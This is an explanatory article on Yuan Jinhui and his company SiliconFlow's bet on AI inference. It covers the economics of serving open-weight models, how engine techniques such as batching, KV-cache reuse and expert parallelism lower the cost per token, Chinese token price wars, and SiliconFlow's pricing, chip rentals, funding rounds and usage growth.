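# Yuan Jinhui and SiliconFlow's bet on falling AI inference costs

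## Who is Yuan Jinhui, and why did he bet on inference?

Yuan Jinhui (袁进辉) is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder of SiliconFlow, a Beijing company that runs AI models made by other developers and sells access to them. He had spent most of the decade before August 2023 working on software for training models. That month he turned to software for running them. He thought running models would become a larger business than training them, and that better software could make running them much cheaper.

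A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets these numbers before the model goes into use. Inference is the computation that runs each time someone sends the model a request. Both process text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and providers usually charge for each token the model reads or writes.

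Some AI developers keep their models' parameters private, but the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the parameters of many of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. These are called open-weight models. Most customers would rather not buy servers, so some companies host models and let customers' programs call them over the internet. This is called model as a service, or MaaS. Hu explains in *SiliconFlow does AI integration* that OpenAI's programming interface is a form of MaaS, while ChatGPT is a finished consumer product. SiliconFlow's version of MaaS is to host models from several developers on several makes of chip.

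Yuan's company writes its own inference engine, the software that loads a model onto chips, feeds it users' requests and schedules when each one runs. The engine affects the price because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. If one provider's engine produces two million tokens per hour on a chip and another's produces four million with the same model and hardware, the second provider pays half as much for chips per token. In its June 2026 application to list its shares in Hong Kong, SiliconFlow gives lower cost per token as one of the engine's purposes.

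### From training software to running models

After studying computer science at Xidian University, Yuan went to Tsinghua for a doctorate under the AI scientist Zhang Bo, according to Hu. He later worked at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where he was lead author of LightLDA (2015), a system for training topic models.

A topic model sorts the words in a collection of documents into themes. The straightforward way to train one is to go through the text word by word, calculating a probability for every topic each time, so a model with a million topics needs about a million calculations per word. LightLDA instead used a small amount of computation to draw a candidate topic, then accepted or rejected it by a rule that keeps the final statistics correct. The computation for that step stayed the same however many topics there were. Yuan and his co-authors reported training a model with a million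 topics and a million-word vocabulary, a trillion parameters in all, on 200 billion tokens of text with as few as eight machines. People usually assumed that work on this scale needed thousands. LightLDA was an early example of what Yuan would later try to sell, which was software rewritten to do the same job on far less hardware.

In 2017 he founded OneFlow, which built a training framework, the software researchers use to define and train neural networks. Large networks do not fit on one chip, and at the time programmers largely had to decide for themselves which chip held which part of the data and parameters, and when the chips exchanged results. OneFlow designed its framework to let programmers state how to divide each array of numbers and have the software work out the communication between chips.

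This was hard to charge for. When OneFlow released its framework as open-source software in 2020, Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch were already free and had most of the users. Few organisations trained models large enough to need OneFlow, and those that did tended to have their own engineers.

OneFlow's first buyer was a start-up called Light Year Beyond. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the internet company Meituan, had launched it in early 2023 to build a Chinese equivalent of ChatGPT. Wang fell ill within months, and Meituan agreed to take over Light Year Beyond at the end of June. Hu shortens these events, writing that Meituan bought OneFlow.

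Yuan founded SiliconFlow two months later, on 29 August 2023, according to its listing application. He subscribed all of the RMB1 million registered capital, and the application lists four co-founders: Liu Juncheng, Zeng Hua, Zhao Zhen and Hu Jian. Some of the company's early funding came from the people who had ended up owning OneFlow. Wang Huiwen put RMB5 million into the first round that December, which valued the company at RMB280 million, and Tianjin Sankuai, a Meituan company, joined the next round.

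The commercial reasons for the switch are easy to infer. A training framework has a few dozen serious customers at most, whereas anyone who builds a product on a model needs inference every day for as long as the product has users. The timing also helped. In July 2023, Meta had released Llama 2, an open-weight model whose licence allowed most commercial use, so independent companies now had a model they could host.

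### The argument and who made it

Yuan argues that inference will need more computing than training, that software can cut its cost by large factors, and that cheaper tokens will lead to more use. Surprisingly few dated statements of this argument are in his own words, and most come from his company or from reporters.

The clearest statement about how much computing inference would use is in a blog post of 14 November 2025, in which SiliconFlow (2025) said it had predicted in 2023 that "the vast majority of computing power" would go to inference. The post summarises a speech by Pan Yang, whom it calls a co-founder, although the listing application does not include him among the co-founders. The post is weak evidence of what Yuan said in 2023, because it is the company's own account, given two years later when the forecast appeared to be coming true. Yuan's decision to start again in inference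 after six years of work on training software is better evidence.

Pan gave two reasons for the shift. The number of customers and their usage were growing exponentially, and so was the computation each task required. These effects multiply, so if three times as many people use a model and each task takes ten times as many tokens, the load rises thirtyfold.

The argument has been illustrated by comparing training data to a swimming pool and inference data to an endless river, though it is unclear whether the words are Yuan's or a reporter's. A training set is finite, while requests keep arriving for as long as anyone uses the model. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, since developers keep training new models and run many experiments before each one.

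Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek’s Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025) comes closer to Yuan's own views. Published on 12 February, weeks after the R1 model made DeepSeek famous, it opens by paraphrasing an "industry veteran", evidently Yuan, who urged other Chinese companies to strengthen their products' inference capabilities. The advice is ambiguous because the Chinese word 推理 means both "inference" and "reasoning", and R1 was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. The advice could therefore be about making models cheaper to serve or better at reasoning. Caixin explains the term as the mechanism by which a model generates its responses, which suggests the first meaning but doesn't settle the question.

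Pan again provides the closest thing to a number for the claim about cost. According to SiliconFlow's post on his speech, he said the cost of a single model may fall tenfold a year. The post does not separate the effect of software from that of newer chips or cheaper hardware. No forecast of a fall by orders of magnitude has turned up in Yuan's own words. SiliconFlow makes a more modest claim than Pan in the industry overview of its listing application, where it presents system software as a way to get more tokens out of existing hardware but gives no general figure for the gain.

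The last step, from cheaper tokens to more use, is an old idea in economics. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain had burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because efficiency made steam worth using in more places. If the price of tokens falls to a tenth, customers must buy more than ten times as many for the seller's revenue to grow.

Pan's speech is hard to reconcile with this step. He spoke of an "illusion of decreasing costs". Any given model gets cheaper, but users move on to the newest and most capable ones, whose prices stay roughly level, and each task consumes more tokens than before. On this account, use grows because models become more capable. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which wrote the market study behind SiliconFlow's industry overview, likewise attributes the growth of token use in China mainly to better models and longer, multi-step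 tasks. Low prices may still permit this growth, which is a weaker claim than that they cause it. A program that reads and writes a million tokens to finish one job is affordable at one dollar per million tokens but too expensive for most purposes at a hundred.

### Does inference use more computing than training?

Published figures on this variously count chips sold, money spent or tokens processed. The chip figures support Yuan's bet. According to the research firm IDC, cards intended for inference made up 57.6% of shipments of accelerators (specialised chips for AI computation) for China's data centres in 2024, compared with 33% for training cards.

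However, shipment figures count cards, and training cards are usually more powerful. If the average training card had only 1.75 times the computing power of the average inference card, the two groups would have equal total computing power. Buyers can also use training chips for inference later. American export controls kept the strongest training chips out of China, but Nvidia could still sell Chinese customers the H20, which has reduced computing power but plenty of memory bandwidth, making it suitable for inference. Part of the 57.6% may therefore reflect which chips buyers could get.

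However, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. By that estimate, inference made up less than 30% of the total, even though ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users that year.

The breakdown also shows that any comparison between inference and training depends on what counts as "training". Epoch found that most of the $7 billion went to experiments and other research runs, and less than $1.5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Inference spending was already higher than spending on those final runs, but well below spending on all the work a laboratory does to develop a model. The prediction that SiliconFlow recalls from 2023 could refer to either comparison, and the industry obscures the difference by calling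 all of that work "training".

Leaked figures that the writer Ed Zitron published in November 2025 narrow the gap. They put OpenAI's spending on inference at about $3.8 billion for 2024 and more than twice that, about $8.7 billion, for the first nine months of 2025. If the 2024 figure is right and Epoch's estimate for research stands, inference's share that year was nearer 43%.

SiliconFlow's listing application cites a Frost & Sullivan study, for which the company paid RMB550,000. The study says that the centre of computing demand is moving from training to inference, but gives no percentage for either. It also says that a model will process far more tokens over its life than it did in training. That is probably true of any popular model, but each token takes more computing in training than in inference. By a standard approximation, inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter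 for each token, while training takes about six, because the model must process the token and then work backwards to adjust its parameters. A model trained on D tokens therefore has to process about 3D tokens for its users before inference has taken as much arithmetic as the training run did.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so V3 would have to process about 44 trillion tokens before inference had taken as much computation as training. Frost & Sullivan estimates that China's token supply market processed 142.5 trillion tokens in 2024 and 2,426.3 trillion in 2025. IDC's count of enterprise MaaS use, which Hu cites, is somewhat lower, at 114 trillion and 1,940 trillion, but it also grew by a factor of 17. If a model of V3's size had processed all of Frost & Sullivan's tokens, inference would have taken roughly as much computation as three V3 training runs in 2024 and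 55 in 2025.

The figure of fifty-five is less decisive once experiments are counted. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total research computing in 2024 was more than three times what its final training runs used. At that ratio, China's 2025 inference would have equalled the full research effort behind at most sixteen models like V3, and the country has a dozen or so serious developers, each releasing several models a year. Many of the tokens also took less computing because they went through smaller models or repeated text that a provider had already processed and stored. But the market total probably leaves out much of the inference that large internet companies run for their own chatbots. Overall, inference in China seems to have gone from clearly behind training in 2024 to roughly level with it in 2025. Frost & Sullivan projects another twentyfold rise in 2026, to about 50,000 trillion tokens,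 and training would have to grow almost as fast to keep up.

Yuan's company, SiliconFlow, trains no foundation models of its own. It only needed enough customers who would pay an outsider to run inference for them. Its business was much smaller than the market totals suggest. SiliconFlow processed 36.7 trillion tokens in 2025 across all the models it hosted. Even if every token had gone through a model the size of V3, the total computation would have been less than DeepSeek used to train V3 once.

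## How can software make a token cheaper, and how far have prices fallen?

A company that rents chips by the hour can work out the cost of its tokens from the rent, the speed of the chip and the share of time the chip has work to do:

Cost per million tokens = hourly chip rent × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

Tokens per second is the throughput of one chip while it is busy. Utilisation is the share of rented capacity doing useful work, from 0 to 1. A chip that rents for $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens per second makes 3.6 million tokens in a fully busy hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.56. If the chip is busy for only half the hour, the cost doubles to $1.11.

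An inference engine has to raise throughput or utilisation to make tokens cheaper, because it can't lower the rent of a given chip. These goals conflict because the methods that raise throughput most also need many simultaneous users.

### Getting more tokens from a chip

A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt, processing many tokens at once, and in decode it writes the answer one token at a time. The chip's speed at arithmetic mostly limits prefill. Memory mostly limits decode, because the chip must fetch the parameters again for each new token and does relatively little arithmetic with them.

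*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow combined the main ways to lower the cost of a token when running DeepSeek's R1 model on a large Huawei cluster. The simplest is batching, in which the software generates the next token for many users' requests in the same step, so it reads the model's parameters once for the whole batch. Throughput is the number of requests in the batch divided by the time each user waits for a token. With 96 requests and a wait of 49.4 milliseconds, a chip produces about 1,943 tokens per second. A larger batch raises throughput, but each user waits longer for each token.

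The KV cache stores intermediate results for the earlier text, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each new token. Without it, throughput on long texts would be much lower. But each request needs its own cache, and the memory these caches take up limits how many requests a chip can handle at once. On the Huawei cluster, each chip handled 128 requests at once when prompts and answers were 1,024 tokens each, but only 96 when prompts were 4,096 tokens long.

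An engine can also keep a cache after a request ends and reuse it when another request begins with the same text, as happens at every turn of a chat. When 90% of the prompt was already cached, prefill throughput on the Huawei cluster was 2.28 times what it was without reuse. Reuse requires a lot of storage and a fast network. Over a slower network in the same cluster, throughput was up to a third lower.

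Separating prefill from decode gives each stage its own group of chips. On a shared chip, one long prompt can hold up other users' answers, so the engine has to keep batches small to stay within its delay limit. With separate groups, each can use the batch size that suits it, which raises throughput. The provider then has to move each request's KV cache between the groups, and it needs enough chips for both. If it misjudges the mix of long prompts and long answers, one group sits idle.

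Expert parallelism applies to models such as R1, in which most layers are divided into 256 sub-networks called experts. Each token uses only eight experts per layer, which saves arithmetic but makes batching less effective. If 96 requests each send a token to eight experts, each expert receives three tokens on average, and the system has to read all of that expert's parameters from memory to process them. Expert parallelism spreads the experts over many chips. With 160 chips, each with 96 requests in progress, every expert receives about 480 tokens per step, and each chip has far fewer parameters to read.

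The drawback is that this arrangement needs at least 160 chips for decode alone, a very fast network between them and some 15,000 requests in progress at all hours. At full capacity, it would generate about 27 billion tokens a day. SiliconFlow's whole service averaged 163 billion tokens a day in December 2025, but that total included prompts and was spread over many models. Probably only its most popular models had enough traffic to fill such a deployment.

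Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the parameters occupy and roughly halves the time to read them, which raises throughput and leaves more room for KV caches. The rounding can make a model less accurate. SiliconFlow made the 8-bit version of R1 for the Huawei cluster, and Zuo and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. The 8-bit version's largest loss was 0.7 percentage points, and it scored slightly higher on some tests.

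In the November 2025 speech that SiliconFlow summarised, Pan Yang complained that the same open-weight model performs quite differently depending on how each provider has compressed and optimised it. The cheapest tokens may therefore come from a worse version of the model.

### DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's CloudMatrix384

CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chips and 192 ordinary processors through a network that lets any chip write directly into another's memory. Zuo and colleagues used 160 chips for decode and 96 for prefill. Each Ascend 910 contains two dies, so the decode group had 320 places for experts, one per die. They filled these with the 256 distinct experts, 32 spare copies to relieve the busiest ones, and 32 copies of a shared expert that every token uses. Ten of the paper's authors worked at SiliconFlow, including the co-founder Liu Juncheng, but Yuan was not an author.

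The team tested decode with 4,096-token prompts under three limits on how long a user waits for each token. The last column below shows the result of the cost formula, assuming full utilisation and a rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Limit on delay per token | Requests in progress per chip | Output tokens per second per chip | Chip cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 96 | 1,943 | $0.29 |
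| 30 milliseconds | 24 | 974 | $0.57 |
| 15 milliseconds | 8 | 538 | $1.03 |

At the 50-millisecond limit, a user receives about 20 tokens per second, faster than most people read. Tightening the limit to 15 milliseconds makes the answer arrive a little over three times as fast but cost about three and a half times as much.

SiliconFlow reports a decode rate of more than 1,920 tokens per second per chip. At that rate, a fully used chip generates 6.9 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.29 per million. At 25% utilisation, the cost rises to $1.16. A competitor whose engine is half as fast but whose chips are busy half the time would have the same cost, so low utilisation can cancel the savings from a faster engine.

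The $0.29 also leaves out prefill, which would have been the larger expense in this test. The prompts had 4,096 tokens and the answers 256, a ratio of sixteen input tokens to each output token. Each prefill chip processed 5,655 tokens per second, which works out to about $0.10 per million input tokens at the same rent. The sixteen million input tokens for every million output tokens therefore cost about $1.57, bringing the total to roughly $1.86 per million output tokens, before any idle time, staff or electricity that the rent doesn't include.

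The system guesses one extra token at each step and checks it at the next. For the decode rate, the team assumed that 70% of these guesses would be right. If only half were, the rate would fall to about 1,700.

Zuo and colleagues emphasise that their system produced more tokens per unit of computing power than published results on Nvidia chips. But what matters to a customer is how many tokens a dollar of rent buys. Per chip, the open-source engine SGLang reached 2,172 tokens per second on Nvidia's H100, and DeepSeek reported 1,850 for its own service on the H800. The Huawei chip is in the same range, so it is cheaper per token only if its rent is low enough. The result is still valuable for a Chinese company that may struggle to get Nvidia chips at all.

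Yuan reportedly said that expert parallelism raised output "dozens of times", but the baseline is unclear. A chip serving a single user would fit the Huawei figures. At the 15-millisecond pace, it would generate 67 tokens per second, and 1,943 is 29 times as many. But that compares a large, full deployment with a chip that does no batching, which no serious provider would run. The gain over a competent engine on fewer chips must be much smaller.

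### How far have prices fallen?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

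OpenAI matched o3's score at less than 1/700 of the cost by using a different model on newer chips with newer serving software. The 13-fold figure combines the effects of these three changes with changes in profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, perhaps because the first seller can briefly charge a premium. In a comment on their article, a reader named Nils Lehr raised the related objection that some of the fall may come from investors subsidising users.

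The two authors also say that the cost of AI has fallen six times faster than the cost of computing. If they are comparing rates of exponential decline, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper a year, and better models, better software and thinner margins together account for the remaining factor of more than eight. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall decline of five to ten times a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware and trying to control for competition, it attributes about a threefold yearly gain to algorithms, which includes both smarter models and better ways of running them.

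When DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes a more efficient model, every company that hosts it gets the saving at once. SiliconFlow can get ahead of other hosts only through its own engine and its use of chips, and none of these price series measures the savings from those separately.

In China, list prices began to fall sharply in May 2024. DeepSeek offered its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, and ByteDance and Alibaba soon cut their own prices, Alibaba by up to 97%. DeepSeek more than halved its prices again in September 2025, when it released a model with a cheaper method of processing long texts.

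Prices then rose for a period early in 2026, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), before DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May. Tencent's cloud business halved its price for another developer's model in June. An unnamed industry insider told the newspaper that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity. Analysts quoted in Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) attributed the cuts to lower serving costs, but also to models becoming harder to tell apart and companies competing for market share.

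By the end of June DeepSeek had partly reversed course, announcing a surcharge for busy hours that would bring V4-Pro's peak price to $1.77 per million output tokens (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). This fits the cost formula, because a provider has to rent enough chips for its busiest hour and pay for them all day, so moving some demand to quiet hours raises utilisation. The surcharge also suggests that capacity was short at peak times. It is harder to establish whether chip rents in China rose during 2026, since providers seldom publish what they pay. If rents did rise, they would have cancelled part of the software gain, because a doubling of rent offsets a doubling of throughput.

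### The engineering behind one price cut

On 27 May 2026 the phone and car maker Xiaomi permanently cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99% and stopped charging more for longer prompts. The company's explanation was that improvements to its inference system had lowered the cost of each token, according to 每日经济新闻's *雷军宣布：大幅降价，最高降99%！* (2026). Three days later its engineers published the details in *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026).

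Most of the saving starts with the model's design. In an ordinary model, every layer compares each token with all the text before it. In MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 60 of the 70 layers compare it with only the last 128 tokens. For long texts, this cuts both the arithmetic for those comparisons and the size of the KV cache to about a seventh.

When Xiaomi first offered the model to customers, though, the open-source engine it used stored the full cache for every layer, so the design saved no memory in practice. Xiaomi's engineers rewrote the cache system to keep separate stores for the two kinds of layer and discard what the 60 layers no longer needed. They also had the chip fetch stored results for upcoming layers while computing the current one, so reading the cache added almost no time.

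This is good evidence for Yuan's view that serving software matters, since the same model on the same chips became much cheaper to run. But the saving doesn't fully explain the price cut, because a sevenfold saving would justify a reduction of about 86%, and only on long texts. A 99% cut is easiest to justify for prompt text that is already in the cache, where the remaining cost is tiny. Competition probably explains some of the rest, as Xiaomi acted just after DeepSeek.

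Xiaomi also charged more for speed. In June it offered a version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro that generated text about ten times as fast for three times the price (Xiaomi, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, 2026). The offer was a two-week promotion for selected customers, so the price may not have covered the cost.

### Why bills can rise while tokens get cheaper

A customer's bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If a chatbot answer takes 1,000 tokens at 10 yuan per million, it costs 0.01 yuan. If the price later falls to 1 yuan per million and the customer gives an AI agent a job that takes a million tokens, the job costs 1 yuan. The bill is 100 times larger even though the price per token has fallen by 90%, but the agent may well have done more than 100 times as much useful work.

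This effect is behind Pan's "illusion of decreasing costs". He concluded that newer models and longer tasks had kept the cost of running an application from falling significantly.

His claim that the newest models keep roughly the same price has mixed support. In September 2026 Xiaomi was charging 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens for MiMo-V2.5, according to 虎嗅's *一边烧钱，一边降价，大模型靠什么赚钱？* (2026). DeepSeek had set the same prices for V2, a far less capable model, more than two years earlier. But DeepSeek's 75% cut applied to one of its best models, which is hard to reconcile with stable prices for top models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by November some Chinese developers were competing on cost, while at least one was charging frontier prices for frontier capability.

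Pan's point about token use is strongest for agents, because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history. By the end the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens of input. At 1 yuan per million tokens, that input costs 2.55 yuan.

But only 100,000 of those tokens are new, and an engine that has kept the KV cache doesn't need to process the rest again. DeepSeek's price for cached input on V4-Pro fell to 0.025 yuan per million tokens in May 2026. At that price for the repeated tokens, and still 1 yuan per million for the new ones, the input bill for the same job drops to about 0.16 yuan.

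## What did SiliconFlow sell, and how did it price it?

For its first nine months SiliconFlow had only its inference engine to sell. According to SiliconFlow's *Business* (2026), a chapter of its listing application, the team had several open-weight models running by October 2023. In November it began adding 8-bit arithmetic, and in December it started on plug-ins to let the engine run on different makers' chips. The first revenue also came in December, when two individuals bought software subscriptions for a total of RMB6,000.

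In May 2024 the company began selling tokens as well, through a hosted platform called SiliconCloud.

### SiliconCloud and its free tokens

*SiliconCloud*, a SiliconFlow promotional page from about August 2024 (judging by the models it lists), described the company's platform as a "token factory" that would give developers "token freedom". "Token freedom" borrows a Chinese internet expression for being able to buy something without looking at the price. SiliconFlow promised that developers could launch a product widely without worrying about computing costs.

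SiliconFlow offered several small models for free, including Alibaba's Qwen2 7B and Zhipu's GLM4 9B. Each has under ten billion parameters, so it needs little computing per token. SiliconFlow also sold "Pro" versions of some free models. The free version had a fixed limit on requests, while a Pro customer could raise the limit by spending more. Qwen2 7B Pro cost 0.35 yuan per million tokens in early 2025, so a developer who used a million tokens a day on the free version saved about 128 yuan a year.

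New users also received 20 million tokens for signing up, and the company encouraged them to invite others with a link, a code or a QR image. The tokens were worth 14 yuan at the 0.7 yuan per million that SiliconFlow charged for Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized model. The credit had no expiry date. When the company replaced it with vouchers in late 2025, it made unused balances valid until the end of 2099.

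Larger customers had two other ways to buy. From July 2024 they could reserve chips for their own use, paying either a fixed fee or a charge per token. From April 2025 they could have SiliconFlow's full software platform installed on their own machines, for a licence fee plus installation and maintenance charges. Twenty customers bought these installations in 2025, at an average of RMB1.3 million each. The 716,000 customers who paid for shared access spent an average of about RMB20 each that year, an estimate based on revenue excluding reserved capacity.

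### The DeepSeek launches

SiliconFlow had hosted DeepSeek's models since V2 in mid-2024, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. Its earliest known price cut dates from this period, though the evidence is poor. Daily News' *SiliconFlow Faces High Demand for DeepSeek-V2.5*, an undated machine-written summary, gives a reduced price of 0.6 yuan per million tokens for a version called DeepSeek-V2-Fast. DeepSeek itself charged more for both input and output.

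Before DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly advised Yuan to have at least 20 Nvidia H800 servers ready, and ideally 80. Yuan hesitated after doing the calculations.

Eighty servers with eight H800s each have 640 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them would have cost about RMB6.7 million a month, almost as much as SiliconFlow's revenue for all of 2024. V3's introductory price was RMB2 per million output tokens. Even if customers had bought only output tokens, SiliconFlow would have needed to sell about 112 billion a day to cover the rent, and its entire platform was processing 47.8 billion tokens a day. The company had RMB49.7 million in cash at the end of 2024. Twenty servers would have cost a quarter as much but left less room for expert parallelism.

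Then DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and became famous within a week. On 1 February, during the Chinese New Year holiday, SiliconFlow and Huawei Cloud launched a service running R1 and V3 on Huawei's Ascend chips, which SiliconFlow describes as the first such service on Chinese-made chips. Demand that DeepSeek could not meet was going to other providers. On 6 February, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its own programming interface because it was short of capacity.

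Demand soon exceeded what SiliconFlow could serve. SiliconFlow's *Release notes* (2026) record a limit of 30 requests an hour on the ordinary versions of R1 and V3 from 22 February until 7 March, when the company lifted it. The limit did not apply to the Pro versions. According to SiliconFlow's documentation from the time, users could spend gift credit on the ordinary versions, but the Pro versions accepted only money they had paid in.

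Many of the new users wanted a chatbot, but SiliconFlow mainly sold access to models for use in other programs. To chat, these users had to copy a key from its website into a separate chat application. Tencent added R1 to its Yuanbao app on 13 February and other large companies did the same, so casual users could soon use the model for free with no setup.

The user figures fit this account. SiliconFlow had 127,000 registered users at the end of 2024 and 9.2 million a year later, but at least 3.7 million of them never used the shared service in 2025. In the first four months of 2026 it had 1.45 million active users, about a quarter of the 2025 total. But it had 643,000 paying customers, 90% of the 2025 total, so it seems to have lost mostly users who were not paying.

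### Prices beside DeepSeek's own

LobeHub, the developer of a chat application, copied SiliconFlow's early 2025 prices into the application's source code, which remains a good record of them. SiliconFlow charged the same price as DeepSeek for R1. It also matched DeepSeek's introductory price for V3, and a note in the code marks a rise on 9 February, the day that offer ended. For the older V2.5, SiliconFlow charged a flat 1.33 yuan, which is the average of DeepSeek's 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output if a user sends two tokens for every one received.

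By the summer of 2026 the two companies' prices had separated. The table gives yuan per million tokens of new input and of output.

| Model and date | SiliconFlow | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| V3, to 8 February 2025 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| V3 (Pro version), from 9 February 2025 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 |
| R1, February 2025 | 4 / 16 | 4 / 16 |
| V3.2, from 30 June 2026 | 4 / 6 | 2 / 3 at launch |
| V4-Pro, from July 2026 | 12 / 24 | 3 / 6 outside peak hours |

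SiliconFlow ended its own discount on V4-Pro on 30 June, while DeepSeek had made its 75% cut permanent. SiliconFlow was charging twice DeepSeek's peak rate of roughly 12 yuan for output. On 3 August it raised the price of cached input on V4-Pro from 0.1 yuan to 1 yuan, forty times what DeepSeek had charged since May.

The increase in the cached price matters most for agents. For the 50-step job in the previous section, the input bill on SiliconFlow's V4-Pro would have risen from about 1.45 yuan to 3.65.

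SiliconFlow says it sets prices by reference to the market and the model developer's prices, sometimes with a discount. Its pricing fit that policy better in 2025 than in 2026. The June increases came days before it applied to list its shares, so it may have wanted to show investors better margins. Chips were also scarce, and SiliconFlow expected supply to stay tight in the near to medium term. A customer who only wanted V4-Pro could get it much more cheaply from DeepSeek.

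From September 2026, SiliconFlow did reward customers for using idle chips, charging half price for another model, V4-Flash, between 2 and 8 in the morning.

### Rented chips from many makers

SiliconFlow rents almost all its computing. Buying the 80 servers that Liang recommended, at roughly RMB2 million each, would have cost three times the company's cash. According to its listing application, the company preferred short rentals early on because they were flexible, although they cost more per hour than long contracts. It now plans to sign annual contracts. It also has arrangements with regional computing centres, which supply the machines in return for a share of the revenue.

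American export controls explain much of the interest in chips other than Nvidia's. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, but the United States banned its export there in October 2023, so Chinese companies had to compete for the ones already in the country. SiliconFlow's engine runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD and five Chinese makers. The company says that Chinese chips rent for substantially less than Nvidia's and that adapting the engine to a new chip takes about three months.

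Some of these chips are also slower. SiliconFlow reports that Moore Threads' S5000 produces just over 1,000 output tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3, about half what it reports for Huawei's chip with R1, a similar model. If the test conditions were comparable, the S5000 would have to rent for about half as much as Huawei's chip to produce output at the same cost.

### Other developers' models

SiliconFlow presents itself as independent of any single supplier, which lets customers switch models without changing provider. It also avoids the cost of training models. By mid-2026 it had hosted more than 170 models, many of which it had since withdrawn. It offered Ant Group's Ling-1T for only weeks in the autumn of 2025, and in March 2026 it withdrew Qwen2 7B and GLM4 9B, the free models from the early advertisements. Its engineers have to keep adapting the engine to new model designs, and any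 developer whose model becomes popular can sell it directly, as DeepSeek does.

SiliconFlow's independence has limits. Huawei's investment arm and Alibaba are shareholders, and Alibaba sells cloud computing, makes chips and develops the Qwen models. SiliconFlow's largest customer in 2025 was a chip company. The second-largest customer, whose description fits Huawei, bought RMB7.1 million of on-premise software that year. Another company in the same group supplied SiliconFlow with RMB12.6 million of computing.

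### The disagreement over open source

Liang reportedly thought an inference engine had to be open source. Yuan kept SiliconFlow's closed.

Liang has a good case. Chip makers and model developers often add support for their products to the popular open-source engines themselves, while SiliconFlow has 67 research and development staff to support seven makes of chip and a constant supply of new models. In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek also published parts of its serving software, including its library for expert parallelism. Every competitor could then use some of the methods SiliconFlow was trying to sell.

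Yuan's experience with OneFlow's free framework, which was hard to charge for, suggests a reason not to publish SiliconFlow's engine. On-premise customers, who provided 47% of revenue in 2025, pay for a licence to the engine. Publishing it would have put much of that revenue at risk.

Keeping the engine closed makes sense only if it stays well ahead of the free ones. SiliconFlow claims that its engine raises throughput three to five times, but gives no baseline. More usefully, it reports that performance on DeepSeek-V3 improved by more than 50% at a state-owned power company that had found open-source software too slow. A gain of that size is worth paying for, but an open-source project could close the gap within a few releases.

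### Who funded it

The figures below come from SiliconFlow's *History, Development and Corporate Structure* (2026), another chapter of the listing application. The valuations include the new money.

| Round | Agreed | Raised (RMB million) | Valuation (RMB million) | Investors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | December 2023 | 47 | 280 | Sinovation Ventures, Wang Huiwen |
| Angel+ | May 2024 to January 2025 | 66 | 566 | Huawei's Hubble, Zhipu, Qihoo 360 |
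| Pre-A | January 2025 | 71 | 985 | Puhua Fund |
| A | May to June 2025 | 286 | 2,286 | Alibaba, Hubble |
| A+ | February to March 2026 | 220 | 3,120 | Guotai Jun'an funds |
| B | April 2026 | 520 | 5,020 | Kingdee |
| B+ | June 2026 | 740 | 7,740 | Biren, SenseTime |

Investors agreed to the Pre-A round on 16 January 2025, four days before R1 came out, and finished paying on 20 February. So Yuan was weighing Liang's advice before most of that money had arrived. He sold about RMB38.5 million of his own shares in three of the rounds.

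The company's announcements give larger totals. In June 2026 it announced a B round of more than RMB2 billion (Caixin, *硅基流动完成超20亿元B轮融资 智能体催热MaaS赛道*, 2026), but the B and B+ rounds in the filing total RMB1.26 billion. In September it announced two further rounds and a total of nearly RMB2.9 billion for the year (Caixin, *模型服务商硅基流动完成近9亿元新融资 年内累计融资近29亿元*, 2026). Based on the June announcement, Caixin put the new money at RMB800 million to 900 million. If the annual total is right, the filing implies about RMB1.4 billion.

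### Growth in use

SiliconFlow processed an average of 47.8 billion tokens a day in December 2024, 163.1 billion in December 2025 and 578.5 billion in April 2026. The daily average grew about 3.5-fold in those last four months, slightly more than the 3.4-fold growth of the previous year. On its busiest day in April, the platform processed 1.07 trillion tokens.

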